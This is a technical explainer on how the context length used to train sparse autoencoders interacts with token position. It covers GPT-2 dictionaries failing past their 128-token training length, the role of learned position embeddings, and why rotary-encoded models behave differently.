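# Context length and token position mismatch in sparse autoencoder training

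## What is a sparse autoencoder trained on, and where does context length come in?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model as sums of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to work out what a language model represents at a given moment. For example, one direction may correspond to legal language and another to a person named earlier in the text. To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record its activations and fit the SAE to them.

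The training text usually comes in short pieces, often a few dozen to a couple of thousand tokens long. The language models accept far longer inputs, and some of the most interesting things to study, such as reasoning traces and AI agent logs, are long. An SAE that works near the start of a text may not work far into it, depending on how much activations change along the way and why.

### Tokens, the residual stream and position

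A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its index in that sequence. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step (the MLP) processes each token separately. In most transformers, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at position 50 depends only on tokens 1 to 50.

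*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines the residual stream as the activation vector passed between the model's blocks, or layers. The model keeps one such vector per token, and every layer adds its output to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 entries. Most of the SAEs discussed below take this vector as input at one chosen layer.

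Attention compares tokens by content, so a transformer needs another signal for word order. GPT-2 uses learned absolute position embeddings, with one trained vector for each position from 1 to 1,024. Before the first layer, the model adds each position's vector to the embedding of the token at that position. Position therefore enters the residual stream directly, and an SAE has to reconstruct it along with everything else.

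Most later models, including the Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the stream. Attention scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of a query vector *q* from one and a key vector *k* from the other. Rotary encoding first turns each vector by an angle that its position sets. Writing $R_p$ for the rotation at position *p*, the score for a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* is

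$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot(R_{n-m}\,k),$$

which depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where the pair stands. Position can still reach the stream indirectly, through what attention collects.

### The dictionary and its metrics

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's open suite of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, write the SAE as an encoder and a decoder. For an activation *x*,

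$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The code *f(x)* has many more entries than *x*. Each entry, with its encoder and decoder directions, is a latent, and it is active when its value is above zero. Training minimizes

$$\ell(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, *S* is a penalty on activity and λ sets how much error the SAE may accept in return for a sparser code. Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ, which zeroes negative values, and penalized the sum of the latents' values.

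Two other designs are now common. The OpenAI study *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) uses TopK, in which the encoder keeps the *k* largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which leaves values above a threshold learned for each latent unchanged and zeroes the rest, with a penalty on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE uses *k* latents for every token (16 out of 32,768 in the public Pythia-70M SAEs that Li studies), while the number varies from token to token in a JumpReLU SAE. On unfamiliar input, the number of active latents can therefore drift in a JumpReLU SAE, which is a sign of a problem, but in a TopK SAE it stays at *k* even when the reconstruction is poor.

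That count, averaged over tokens, is L0, the usual measure of sparsity. For accuracy there are two standard measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

Delta loss is the rise in the language model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found FVU roughly comparable across the places in a layer where they trained SAEs, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that even small errors there are harmful because earlier layers can affect later ones only through that stream. Definitions also vary slightly between papers. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026)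 presents a suite of SAEs for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing left to right. Its "explained variance" divides by the squared length of *x* without subtracting the mean, so one minus that figure is not FVU.

FVU measured on short text is also not comparable with FVU measured on long text unless outlier tokens are removed first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran one released Pythia-160M SAE on text and found an FVU of 0.024 on 128-token chunks, 0.063 on 512-token chunks and 0.119 on sequences of 2,049 tokens. Nearly all of this rise comes from a drop in the denominator, the total variance. A small number of tokens have enormous activations along one direction, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share *w* of the variance, then FVU is close to (1 −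 *w*) times the FVU of everything else. The share was 88% on the short chunks and 33% on the long sequences, presumably because such tokens cluster near the start of a sequence and so make up a smaller fraction of longer ones. Outside that direction, FVU improved slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

### Collecting the activations

The procedure for building a training set is much the same everywhere.

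1. Cut a corpus into sequences of at most *L* tokens. *L* is the training length.
2. Run the language model over each sequence and record the vector at the chosen layer for every position, which gives up to *L* vectors per sequence.
3. Drop the vectors that would distort training. Lieberum and colleagues discard those at start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence markers and at padding, the filler that evens out lengths. The Qwen team, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), filters out activations with extremely large norms, which in two of its models turn up mostly at the first token.
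4. Shuffle. Gemma Scope shuffles in buckets of about a million vectors. Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small drew on a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, which, according to Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs* page, Bloom refilled and reshuffled whenever half of it had gone.
5. Train the SAE on batches of shuffled vectors, 4,096 at a time in Gemma Scope.

The outliers in step 3 have a large effect on activation variance. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction in GPT-2 accounted for 97% of the variance on 128-token text, and that excluding the first position reduced this to 4%.

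Between steps 2 and 5 the vectors lose their place in the text. Wang and colleagues describe the operation plainly: they take an array of *B* sequences by *T* positions and flatten it into *B* × *T* separate training examples. The SAE has no input for position and no access to neighboring tokens. With full sequences, and nothing dropped, the quantity it minimizes is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{p=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x_p),$$

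where $x_p$ is the activation at position *p*. The sum stops at *L*. Nothing in training rewards or punishes the SAE for what it does at position *L* + 1. Inside the range every position has the same weight, so the first ten tokens make up 16% of the training set at *L* = 64 and under half a percent at *L* = 2,048.

Treating the vectors as independent draws from one distribution assumes stationarity, meaning that activations follow the same statistics at every position. In GPT-2, this assumption fails badly enough that dictionaries break at positions soon after the context length they were trained on. Even within that length, the assumption holds only approximately, since Gemma Scope's reconstruction error rises over the first few tokens.

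The nominal *L* can also overstate the context lengths the SAE trained on, because many texts are shorter than the limit and late positions are then scarce. In one of Delisle and Tan's measurements, with one WikiText passage per sequence, raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens increased the number of Pythia-160M activations by only about a third, from 9,821 to 13,103.

Packing means joining documents end to end, with a separator between them, and cutting the result into full sequences. This gives every position up to *L* plenty of data, but a token at position 1,500 may be only 40 tokens into its own document, with unrelated text before that. If a 2,048-token sequence holds four 512-token documents, no token has more than 511 earlier tokens from its own document, even though the position index runs to 2,048. How much this matters depends on the corpus. The packed sample that Delisle and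 Tan used had 22 separators in 100,000 tokens, so its documents averaged around 4,500 tokens and most sequences came from a single article. In a corpus of short web pages, many more sequences would mix documents.

### Position index and amount of context

A longer input changes both a token's position index and the amount of earlier text the token has attended to, and packing shows that these are distinct. In a single document read from its first word, both increase together, so a plot of error against position cannot separate their effects.

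The position index and the preceding text affect the activation in different ways. In GPT-2, the index selects a row of the position table, which is added to the residual stream. An SAE trained at *L* = 128 is trained on activations containing only 128 of the 1,024 rows. Rotary encoding adds no such row. With rotary encoding, a longer context increases the range of distances over which attention operates and provides more names, topics and repeated phrases for it to draw on. A longer context also provides more of this material in GPT-2.

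An experimenter can vary a token's position index and the text before it separately. Starting the position count at 500 for a short passage changes the index but not the text. Putting different amounts of related text before a token, with filler to keep its index fixed, does roughly the reverse. Gao and colleagues use a very small version of the first test when they look for token patterns that explain a latent. They insert a padding token at the start of the text to see whether the explanation should depend on absolute position. But the effect of shifting by one token is weak evidence about the effect of shifting by a thousand.

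If the position index causes the damage, short passages placed at many different offsets might be enough to repair a dictionary. If accumulated context causes it, only long documents will supply the missing activations.

### The lengths in use

Gao and colleagues used a context length of 64 tokens for all their experiments, including a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a site for browsing dictionaries, lists the same length for one of the GPT-2 SAEs that OpenAI released (*Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, 2024). Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* used 128 tokens. Bloom's set was among the first open dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* list dates it to February 2024, four months before OpenAI's.

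Context lengths have grown since then, though not everywhere. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs at 2,048 tokens on both diffusion models and the ordinary models they used for comparison. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes new Pythia-70M SAEs trained on text cut off at 192 tokens, and the main experiments in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use 256.

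| Dictionary | Language model | Training length (tokens) | Model's context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 64 | 1,024 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 64 | 8,192 or 32,768 at launch |
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | 128 | 1,024 |
| *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* | Pythia-70M | 192 | 2,048 |
| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-160M | 256 | 2,048 |
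| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2,048 | 8,192 |

Gemma Scope and its successor for the Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), both use 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens for evaluation. This figure of 1,024 does not indicate the training length.

Context windows have grown much faster than the sequence lengths used to train sparse autoencoders. Llama 3.1 and the larger Gemma 3 models accept about 128,000 tokens, and commercial models with million-token windows have been available since 2024. A dictionary trained on 2,048-token sequences has been trained on only the first 1.6% of the positions in a full 128,000-token input. The text used to label latents can be even shorter. Wang and colleagues trained on 2,048-token sequences but collected the examples for their automated explanations of Dream-7B's latents from 128-token windows, so a latent that responds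 to something 1,000 tokens back would be labeled from text too short to include it.

The documented reason for using such short sequences is to save compute. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAEs have an extra learned coefficient per latent for how far its activity carries over from token to token. Across training lengths from 32 to 512 tokens, the median coefficient moved only from 0.122 to 0.151, so the main runs stayed at 256 tokens to avoid the extra compute. That is a fair reason to use short sequences when measuring this coefficient, but it isn't evidence about reconstruction at position 5,000.

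However, compute and storage cannot fully explain the choice of context length. For a given number of vectors, training the SAE takes the same compute whatever sequences they came from, and storing them takes the same space (about 100 tebibytes for eight billion vectors from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, according to Lieberum and colleagues). Only running the language model takes more compute per token as sequences get longer, because each token attends to more predecessors. By a rough count of arithmetic operations, this extra attention work is *L*/(12*d*) of the rest of the model's work, where *L* is the sequence length and *d* is the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, that is under 1% at 64 tokens and 11% at 1,024. For a model of width 4,096, it is 4% at 2,048 tokens but more than twice everything else at 128,000. On this estimate, compute explains why people do not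 train on full windows of 128,000 tokens, but it does not really explain why they would use 64 tokens instead of 1,024.

Variety is the more likely reason for the very short lengths, though this is an inference from the numbers, not a stated motive. Bloom trained on 300 million tokens, which is up to 2.3 million different passages at 128 tokens each but only about 146,000 at 2,048. Neighboring tokens share a topic and much of their content, so vectors from many short passages are closer to the independent samples that the training method assumes. Short passages also add variety to the shuffle buffer, whose 500,000 vectors come from about 3,900 passages at 128 tokens but only 244 at 2,048. Gao and colleagues list the drawback among their limitations, calling 64 tokens "potentially too few" to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviors.

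## What happens when a GPT-2 dictionary reads past its training length, and why?

Bloom's SAEs, which were trained on contexts of 128 tokens, reconstruct GPT-2 small's activations well up to about that position. Past it, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents climb steeply, and GPT-2 predicts text badly when the reconstructions replace its activations. At the model's input, this is fairly clearly because position vectors absent from the SAE's training data activate latents that represent other things. The same problem probably contributes deeper in the model, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

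### How the problem came to light

Bloom's set has one dictionary for the residual stream at the input to each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, so "layer 0" means the stream before any attention and "layer 1" means the stream after the first layer has added its output. The released scores looked good. GPT-2 small's next-token loss is about 3.3, and Bloom measured a loss between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer, when reconstructions replaced the original activations.

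Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce these figures with separate evaluation code and posted the results under the release. Marks picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random. The table shows the run on OpenWebText, the corpus Bloom had trained on.

| Dictionary | L0, Bloom | L0, Marks | Loss, Bloom | Loss, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 3.33 | 6.45 |
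| Layer 7 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

The losses differed even though the sparsity figures matched. A loss of 3.3 is equivalent to an even choice among about 27 tokens, and a loss of 6.45 to an even choice among about 630.

Both researchers first suspected a bug, and Marks thought it equally likely to be in either person's code. Bloom suggested that Marks might have used the wrong activations, a lot of padding or a different corpus. But Marks had already checked the activations against a second software library, and switching to OpenWebText made the loss slightly worse (at layer 1, it rose from 5.95 to 6.45). Bloom then loaded one of Marks's dictionaries, got terrible numbers from that too, and blamed a difference in how the two codebases handled the decoder bias. Correcting for the difference helped with some dictionaries but not others, so Bloom dropped the idea. A separate disagreement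 over reconstruction error was mostly due to scaling.

Logan Riggs, who also worked on dictionaries, found why Marks's results differed from Bloom's. Riggs had loaded Bloom's SAEs and got scores close to Bloom's, but saw performance drop sharply beyond 128 tokens. Bloom's evaluation cut every prompt at 128 tokens, while Marks's code ran on texts of any length. Marks reproduced Bloom's results after applying the 128-token limit.

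L0 rises steeply past position 128, so an average over long texts should be well above Bloom's, but Marks's average in the table is not. Perhaps Marks's code measured sparsity on short passages and loss on long ones, though neither researcher says so.

Marks concluded that the dictionaries did well at the task they were trained for, but that anyone who plugged them into GPT-2 on ordinary text would see things "go off the rails pretty quickly". Marks suggested reporting delta loss both at the training length and on texts of arbitrary length. That seems right, since an evaluation limited to the training length cannot detect this failure.

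A reply in the same thread attributed the break to the combination of learned position embeddings and short training sequences, and predicted that changing either would fix it. Marks had reason to suspect the embeddings because a dictionary Marks had trained for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, did not show the same break. Bloom was surprised by the effect and wanted to try longer training sequences. Neuronpedia still lists the original set beside releases from November 2026.

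### Error by position and by layer

The first systematic test followed on 27 February 2024, in Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom's *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran 100,000 OpenWebText tokens through GPT-2 small at its full context length of 1,024. This gave about 98 sequences, so each position's average comes from about 98 tokens. Staying with the training corpus was a good choice because it keeps the kind of text the same and changes only the length.

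They recorded the reconstruction error, L0 and the sum of the latents' activations at every position and layer. In separate runs, they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the delta loss. They left out the first and last positions.

All of these measures stayed reasonable up to position 128 and then rose sharply. Past that point, many more latents switch on, yet the reconstruction gets worse. L0 can rise because Bloom's SAEs use ReLU, which doesn't fix the number of active latents. If the later activations merely contained something the dictionary had no latent for, the error would grow but L0 could stay the same.

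The damage was much heavier in early layers, roughly 1 to 4, than in late ones. Anders had at first looked only at positions that are powers of two, so the next point after 128 was 256, and everything beyond 128 looked terrible. Riggs recommended plotting every position. The full curves showed that a late layer's dictionary stayed good until about position 200, but layer 0's was good only up to the training length.

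The number of layers after the reconstruction explains part of this pattern. A bad reconstruction at layer 1 passes through eleven more layers before GPT-2 makes its prediction, while one at layer 11 passes through a single layer, so early errors have more layers to spread through. But this can't explain all of it, because L0 and reconstruction error also deteriorate most in the early layers, and both are measured at the layer itself, before any error spreads. The order is also reversed within the training length, where loss increases least at layers 0 and 1.

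Anders and Bloom also found that, at any given layer, the average length of the activation vector hardly changes with position and, if anything, shrinks very slightly. Reconstruction quality varied mainly with position, and showed no obvious trend of comparable size with layer or activation length. So whatever changes past position 128 involves the vectors' direction.

### Short prompts and long prompts

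Average loss on web text is rather abstract, so Anders and Bloom also used two benchmarks in which GPT-2 has to supply a missing word.

On 1,000 questions from LAMBADA, which has short prompts, GPT-2 small was right 26.6% of the time. Replacing an early layer's activations with reconstructions reduced accuracy only a little, but the drop was appreciably larger for a late layer. Anders and Bloom suggest that late layers may have more to represent, even though all twelve dictionaries have the same number of latents.

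Entries in the Children's Book Test are long. In the common-noun version, each one gives twenty sentences of a story and then a sentence with a word missing. GPT-2 small got 41.9% of 1,000 entries right without reconstructions. When dictionary reconstructions replaced its activations at an early layer, it got about 0%. With reconstructions at a late layer, it kept about two thirds of its normal accuracy, or roughly 28%.

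The early-layer dictionaries were the better ones on short prompts but were useless on long ones. Their published losses were within 0.2 of the original model's, so a researcher who used those scores to choose a dictionary for a long-document task would have picked one of the worst.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because children's stories differ from web pages in other ways too. Some of the story prompts also produced activations with very large norms in layers 2 to 5, and the probability of the right answer fell especially far on those prompts. On LAMBADA, the largest norm in a layer was at most about 40% above the smallest. Anders and Bloom could not tell whether the high-norm prompts were unusual relative to GPT-2's training text. The OpenWebText curves are therefore better evidence that length is the cause, while the Children's Book Test gives an idea of how much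 performance a user could lose.

### What goes wrong at layer 0

Layer 0 is the best place to look for a mechanism, because the SAE's input there has only two ingredients. Writing *t* for the embedding of a token and $w_p$ for the vector that GPT-2 adds at position *p*, the input is

$$x = t + w_p.$$

At this layer, no attention has happened yet, so the preceding text has no effect. Any change between position 100 and position 500 must come from the position index rather than accumulated context.

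Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau (2024) took advantage of this in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, so the SAE has only some 51 million possible inputs, and an experimenter can generate them all by adding each token vector to each position vector. Their study is an informal note from a few days' work on one of Bloom's dictionaries, but having every input available leaves little room for sampling error and lets them compare positions using exactly the same tokens.

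They began inside the training length, with the hypothesis that each latent responds either to the token or to the position:

$$f_i(t + w_p) = g_i(t) + h_i(w_p),$$

where for every latent *i* one of the two functions is zero. To find the position latents they averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest of these averages as its score:

$$s_i = \max_p\ \operatorname{mean}_t\ f_i(t + w_p).$$

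A latent that is active at position 40 regardless of the word scores high, while a latent for a particular word scores low because it is inactive on almost every other token. Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents had substantial scores. The two groups hardly overlapped, much as the hypothesis predicts.

Those 50 or so latents describe 128 positions, so most of them cover a range. The exceptions are the first few positions, which each have one latent and sometimes several. Neighboring position vectors are very similar, especially later in the context, and Chughtai and Lau point out that the sparsity penalty discourages a dictionary from keeping several near-identical latents. This works well within the training length. A token at position 90 activates one or more latents for its range of positions, along with any that describe the word.

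Both position latents and token latents become unreliable past position 128, the end of the training length. Position latents become active again far from the positions they represent, so a late token's code looks like that of a much earlier token. Token latents are stable within the training length but become noisy after it, and some activate when they should be off. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" was active on the token "leep" late in the context.

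This may also explain an observation from the Children's Book Test. At layer 0, Anders and Bloom found a few latents that were active in the last 32 tokens of almost every prompt but never improved GPT-2's performance. Latents that respond to unfamiliar positions regardless of the words would produce that pattern, though nobody checked whether these latents respond that way.

The shape of GPT-2's position table suggests why the position latents come back. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance among the 1,024 position vectors, and that in those three dimensions the vectors trace a helix, like the thread of a screw. Seen from a fixed direction, a point moving along a helix swings back and forth while it drifts steadily one way. The position part of a latent's input, before the ReLU, should therefore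 look roughly like

$$A\cos(\omega p + \varphi) + Bp + C,$$

with constants that depend on the latent's encoder direction and bias. Chughtai and Lau did find near-sinusoidal curves, which rise above zero just once in the first 128 positions. The cosine doesn't stop there. As *p* increases, the curve can rise above zero again, and nothing in training pushed it down, because the SAE never received an input from those positions.

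The first 128 positions are also a poor sample of the table. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, Yedidia noticed that the helix frays at its early end, as if the earliest vectors partly used other dimensions. When Yedidia removed the first 100 positions, the fraying disappeared and three dimensions explained substantially more of the variance. Most of the positions in Bloom's training data therefore come from the atypical part of the helix, and the SAE was trained on fewer than 30 of the more than 900 positions in the regular part.

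The norms of the position vectors do not predict any of this, because they vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens (Gibson, 2025). Late position vectors have ordinary norms, which fits the nearly constant activation norms in the OpenWebText test, but they point in directions that were absent from the dictionary's training.

### A missing direction and interference

Chughtai and Lau attribute the large error to two separate faults. First, the SAE has no latent for the new position vector, so it cannot include that vector in its reconstruction. Second, there is interference, in which the new vector activates latents for earlier positions or absent tokens, and these latents add their own directions to the reconstruction.

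A comparison they mention in passing indicates that interference is a worse fault than omission. Past the training length, the SAE's error was significantly larger than that of a random vector with about the same norm as the activation. A random vector in a 768-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the activation *x*, so its squared error is about $2\|x\|^2$. An SAE that output only zeros would have a squared error of $\|x\|^2$, and omission alone cannot take the error above that. The excess must come from interference in what the SAE does output.

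A small worked example shows how this can happen. Take a position vector *w* of length 2 that the SAE never met in training, and ten token latents. Each latent has an encoder direction of length 1 whose overlap with *w* (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.8, a decoder direction that points the same way, and a bias of −1. The token at this position gives these latents no input. Each latent then receives

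$$2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6,$$

which is above zero, so all ten are active at 0.6. Each writes a vector of length 0.6 into the reconstruction, and the part of it that lies along *w* is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Assume that the parts in other directions cancel. Together the ten latents write

$$10 \times 0.48 = 4.8$$

along a direction that needed 2. The error is 2.8. If all ten had stayed off, the SAE would have written nothing along *w* and the error would have been 2.0. In squared terms, which is how SAE training counts it, interference has almost doubled the error, from 4 to 7.84. L0 has gone up by ten, a large rise for Bloom's layer-0 dictionary, which normally has about twelve latents active per token.

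The assumption about canceling is generous. If the ten leftover parts were instead at right angles to one another, the error would be about 3.0.

The error in the example depends on how many latents are active. Each one adds 0.48, so nine or more give a worse reconstruction than writing nothing. With only four, the total is 1.92 and the error is 0.08. The reconstruction would be almost perfect even though the code listed four tokens that are not in the text. A low reconstruction error past the training length therefore does not establish that the latents still match their labels.

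If *w* had appeared in the training data, the SAE would have learned to keep the ten latents off. A bias of −1.6 would have been enough, and so would encoder directions turned slightly away from *w*. Training makes neither correction for positions outside that data.

These numbers are exaggerated, since an overlap of 0.8 is very high. But token latents may still respond to position vectors, even though GPT-2 keeps token and position embeddings largely apart. Yedidia found that token embeddings have little of their magnitude in the three main position dimensions, but a latent's encoder direction need not match its token's embedding. Training shapes that direction to distinguish the token from other tokens and from the positions in the data, and does not penalize any component along an unseen position vector. A small overlap in just ten of the roughly 24,500 token latents, or 0.04% of them,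 can be enough to swamp a code with twelve entries.

### Does the explanation hold in later layers?

As soon as the OpenWebText results were out, a commenter asked whether the problem was that the SAE couldn't represent the position embedding. They proposed testing this by manually adding the position vector to the reconstruction before passing it to the rest of GPT-2.

Anders agreed that this explained most of the layer-0 dictionary's error, but doubted that it explained the errors of the later dictionaries. Layer-0 activations, of which the position vector is only one part, are an order of magnitude smaller than those at any later layer, so from layer 1 on the position vector is a very small part of the SAE's input. Another commenter also thought position was likely only part of the reason, and argued that the encoder can no longer separate features from noise on unfamiliar input.

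The objection is strong against one of the two faults, the failure to reconstruct the position vector. A component with a tenth of the activation's length has a hundredth of its squared length, so leaving the position vector out of the reconstruction entirely would add only about 1% of the activation's squared length to the error. That increase is noticeable when a good dictionary's error is a few percent, but it would not make the error explode.

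The embedding's size does not limit how much interference it can cause, so size alone can't rule interference out. A latent activates when its input crosses a threshold, and in a dictionary of 24,576 latents, a modest change in input may activate many of them. Each then adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. Neither study establishes whether enough latents in layers 1 to 4 are close to their thresholds for this to happen.

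GPT-2's attention heads may also make position a larger part of the stream than the original embedding does. A head in the first layer reads vectors that already include the position embedding, transforms them, and writes the result back into the stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) analyzes this in GPT-2's early layers and describes it as re-encoding the token's position. Anders's comparison covers only the embedding added at the start, so it would miss any position signal that the heads add later.

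Position is still visible in GPT-2's intermediate blocks. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plots activations from these blocks and finds a clear pattern across positions in every pairing of the six main dimensions. The plots show that a consistent position signal survives, but not how much of a single activation it accounts for, because they scale every vector to length 1 and average over many text samples. The averaging makes position stand out by removing most of what is specific to any one text. A position component can be easy to decode and still contribute little variance, a point also made in the analysis of GPT-2's attention heads.

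In Anders and Bloom's measurements, the failure begins near position 128, where the training length ends. This is another reason to take the position explanation seriously beyond layer 0, because the position vectors become new to the SAE exactly there. The text available to a token grows gradually: a token at position 140 has only about 10% more text before it than one at position 127. If accumulated context were the main problem, there would be no reason for a break near 128. Bloom had noticed, anecdotally, that the number of active latents sometimes grows over a prompt, but that would produce a gradual change starting well before the training length ends.

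The pattern across layers also fits this explanation. The position embedding is added before the first layer, and every layer adds more to the residual stream, so the embedding's share should fall with depth. Dictionaries for later layers do degrade less. This isn't decisive, because those dictionaries also differ in other ways. Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient for every layer although activations grow with depth, which in effect weakened the pressure toward sparsity in later layers. Perhaps a few false activations do less harm in a dictionary with 50 to 70 active latents per token than in one with 15.

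Unfamiliar positions are the most likely main cause in the early layers. The evidence for the late layers is thin. The dictionary that worked until about position 200 could be failing because of position, longer context, or both.

The commenter's proposed test could have helped, and Anders called it "really valuable". But neither Anders and Bloom nor Chughtai and Lau report running it, and no result seems to have appeared since.

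The test in its original form might also have been misleading, because adding the position vector to the finished reconstruction supplies the missing direction but doesn't remove the interference. In the worked example, the ten latents already contribute 4.8 where 2 is needed. Adding another 2 makes 6.8, which raises the error from 2.8 to 4.8. An experimenter who saw that would conclude that position was not the problem, even though it accounts for all of the error in the example.

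For layer 0, Anders suggested a better version that gives the SAE only the token embedding and adds the position vector after decoding. In the example, the ten latents then stay off and the error along *w* is zero. Anders expected this to work poorly in practice because a layer-0 dictionary may have learned mixtures of token and position. Chughtai and Lau later found near-complete separation between the two, which makes this less of a worry. But the SAE was never trained on bare token embeddings, so it might be safer to replace the late position vector with one from the training range, such as that of position 64, and swap it back after decoding. This is easy in GPT-2 because the position vectors can be read directly from the model's weights, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes.

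From layer 1 on, subtracting the original positional embedding is no longer enough, because it would leave behind everything the model had computed from that embedding. Attention has already mixed position with content, and Chughtai and Lau do not expect the clean split between position latents and token latents to survive the mixing. A short passage with position indices starting at 500 would be a better test for these layers, since the shift affects every layer.

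Chughtai and Lau thought fine-tuning on a small amount of longer text might repair the GPT-2 dictionaries. They also doubted that the failure matters much for current models, which no longer use learned absolute position embeddings. They cited Pythia, whose dictionaries did not seem to have the problem.

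## Do dictionaries for models with rotary position encoding fail in the same way?

Dictionaries for rotary models probably don't fail in the same way, judging by the models tested. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B on texts eight times as long as those used in training, and the reconstruction error near the end of the texts was only 12% higher than on the training data. GPT-2's early-layer dictionaries failed on texts only slightly longer than those used in training. There is good reason to expect this difference, because rotary models have no position vectors, so longer texts can't introduce new ones. But position still reaches the residual stream indirectly, and the direct evidence comes from few models.

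### How the rotation works

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's activation. Rotary encoding splits the query and the key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position *p*, it turns the point in plane *i* by an angle $p\theta_i$:

$$R_p^{(i)} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos p\theta_i & -\sin p\theta_i\\ \sin p\theta_i & \cos p\theta_i\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d},$$

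where *d* is the number of rotated dimensions and *i* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1. The speeds vary enormously. With *d* = 128, the fastest plane completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Some models use a larger base than 10,000, which makes the slow planes slower still.

As noted earlier, the score for a query *q* at position *m* and a key *k* at position *n* depends only on the distance between them. A single plane's contribution shows why:

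$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q^{\top}R_m^{\top}R_n k = q^{\top}R_{n-m}k = |q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (n-m)\theta\big),$$

where φ is the angle from *q* to *k* before any rotation. Turning back by *m* steps and forward by *n* leaves a net turn of *n* − *m*. The full score is the sum over planes. Two tokens at positions 10 and 14 therefore get the same score as two tokens with the same queries and keys at positions 5,010 and 5,014.

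The head converts its scores into weights $a_{mn}$ and adds up the values:

$$o_m = \sum_{n\le m} a_{mn}\,v_n.$$

The rotation applies to queries and keys but not to values. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) rely on this in their experiments in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. The head's output is thus a mixture of value vectors with no position vector in it, and position can change only the proportions of the mixture.

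In a model with rotary position encoding, the residual stream at the input holds only the token embedding, so a given token has exactly the same activation there at position 10 and at position 10,000. A layer-0 dictionary for such a model therefore cannot fail in the way GPT-2's does.

The index itself doesn't affect deeper layers either. Adding 500 to every position in a passage leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so the attention scores and, apart from rounding, the activations in every layer also stay the same. If a rotary model's dictionary gets worse on long text, the cause must be the larger amount of text before each token. This holds even for models whose developers extended the context range by slowing some of the rotations, as long as the slowdown is fixed, because each angle is still proportional to position.

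### How position still reaches the residual stream

The causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the first token in a text can attend only to itself, while the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens. Mannes and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Haviv and colleagues that language models trained with no position encoding still learn positional information.

For example, suppose a head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and the first token has a distinctive value vector *u*. At position *p* the output contains *u*/*p*. The coefficient falls from 1 at the first token to 0.008 at position 128 and 0.001 at position 1,024, and later layers can estimate position from it. The rest of the output averages over more tokens as *p* grows, so the variation due to particular words shrinks, roughly as $1/\sqrt{p}$ if the tokens are independent.

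Both quantities level off as the text gets longer. Training a dictionary on 128 tokens already covers over 99% of the range of *u*/*p*. GPT-2's position vectors, by contrast, keep moving around a helix into directions that were absent from the dictionary's training data.

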